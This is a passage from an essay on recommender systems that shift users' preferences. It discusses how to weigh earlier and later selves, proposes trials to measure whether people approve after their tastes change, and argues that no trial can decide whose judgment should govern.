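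The ratings also measure something narrower than Pettigrew's, which cover whole lives. The 0.2 is what a jazz song is worth to the listener now. Many pop fans would be happy to become people who love jazz, even though they don't want to hear any tonight. A recommender that infers tastes from clicks has no record of that attitude. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent preferences about changes in preference either. For most changes in musical taste, the earlier and later selves might agree if asked.

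### What evidence can and cannot decide

Researchers could measure how often the earlier and later selves agree. Before a trial, they would ask pop listeners how they would feel about coming to love jazz and how much that future self's opinion should count. They would then randomly assign some of the listeners to a feed that introduced jazz. A year later, they would ask everyone whether they were glad of how their tastes had turned out. If 90 percent were glad in both groups, later approval would give no reason to prefer either feed. If 90 percent were glad in the jazz group and 50 percent in the other, later approval would give some reason to introduce jazz.

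The same trial could test Paul's criticism by comparing people's predictions of their future ratings with the ratings they later gave. Accurate predictions would make averaging more practical, though they would not prove that people had understood beforehand what the change would be like. Researchers could also ask people again after six months away from the system, and again after showing them how it had influenced them. Approval that disappeared at either point would be weak support for the change. For addiction, researchers would need to follow people long enough to see whether a new preference lasted through several relapses.

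Comparing the strength of different selves' preferences is harder. Suppose the happy parent's ratings after adopting were 0.4 and 12.8 instead of 4 and 128. The parent would make all the same choices, because only the scale has changed. But the average for adoption would fall from 38 to 9.2, and staying child-free would win with 12. We can't tell from the parent's choices which scale is right. Reports of happiness might help, but only if people mean the same thing by "very happy" before and after their preferences change.

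Even a common scale would not settle who should judge. Carroll and colleagues assumed complete knowledge of how people would rate everything and how those ratings would change, and still found no objective that was satisfactory in every case. Original Bob and converted Bob could agree on what the system would do to Bob and how strongly each of them felt about it, and still disagree about whether it should do it. A designer who protects Bob but nudges Diana relies on a view about what is good for people, perhaps that exercise is good for them and believing falsehoods is not. No trial can establish that view, so the designer has to argue for it.
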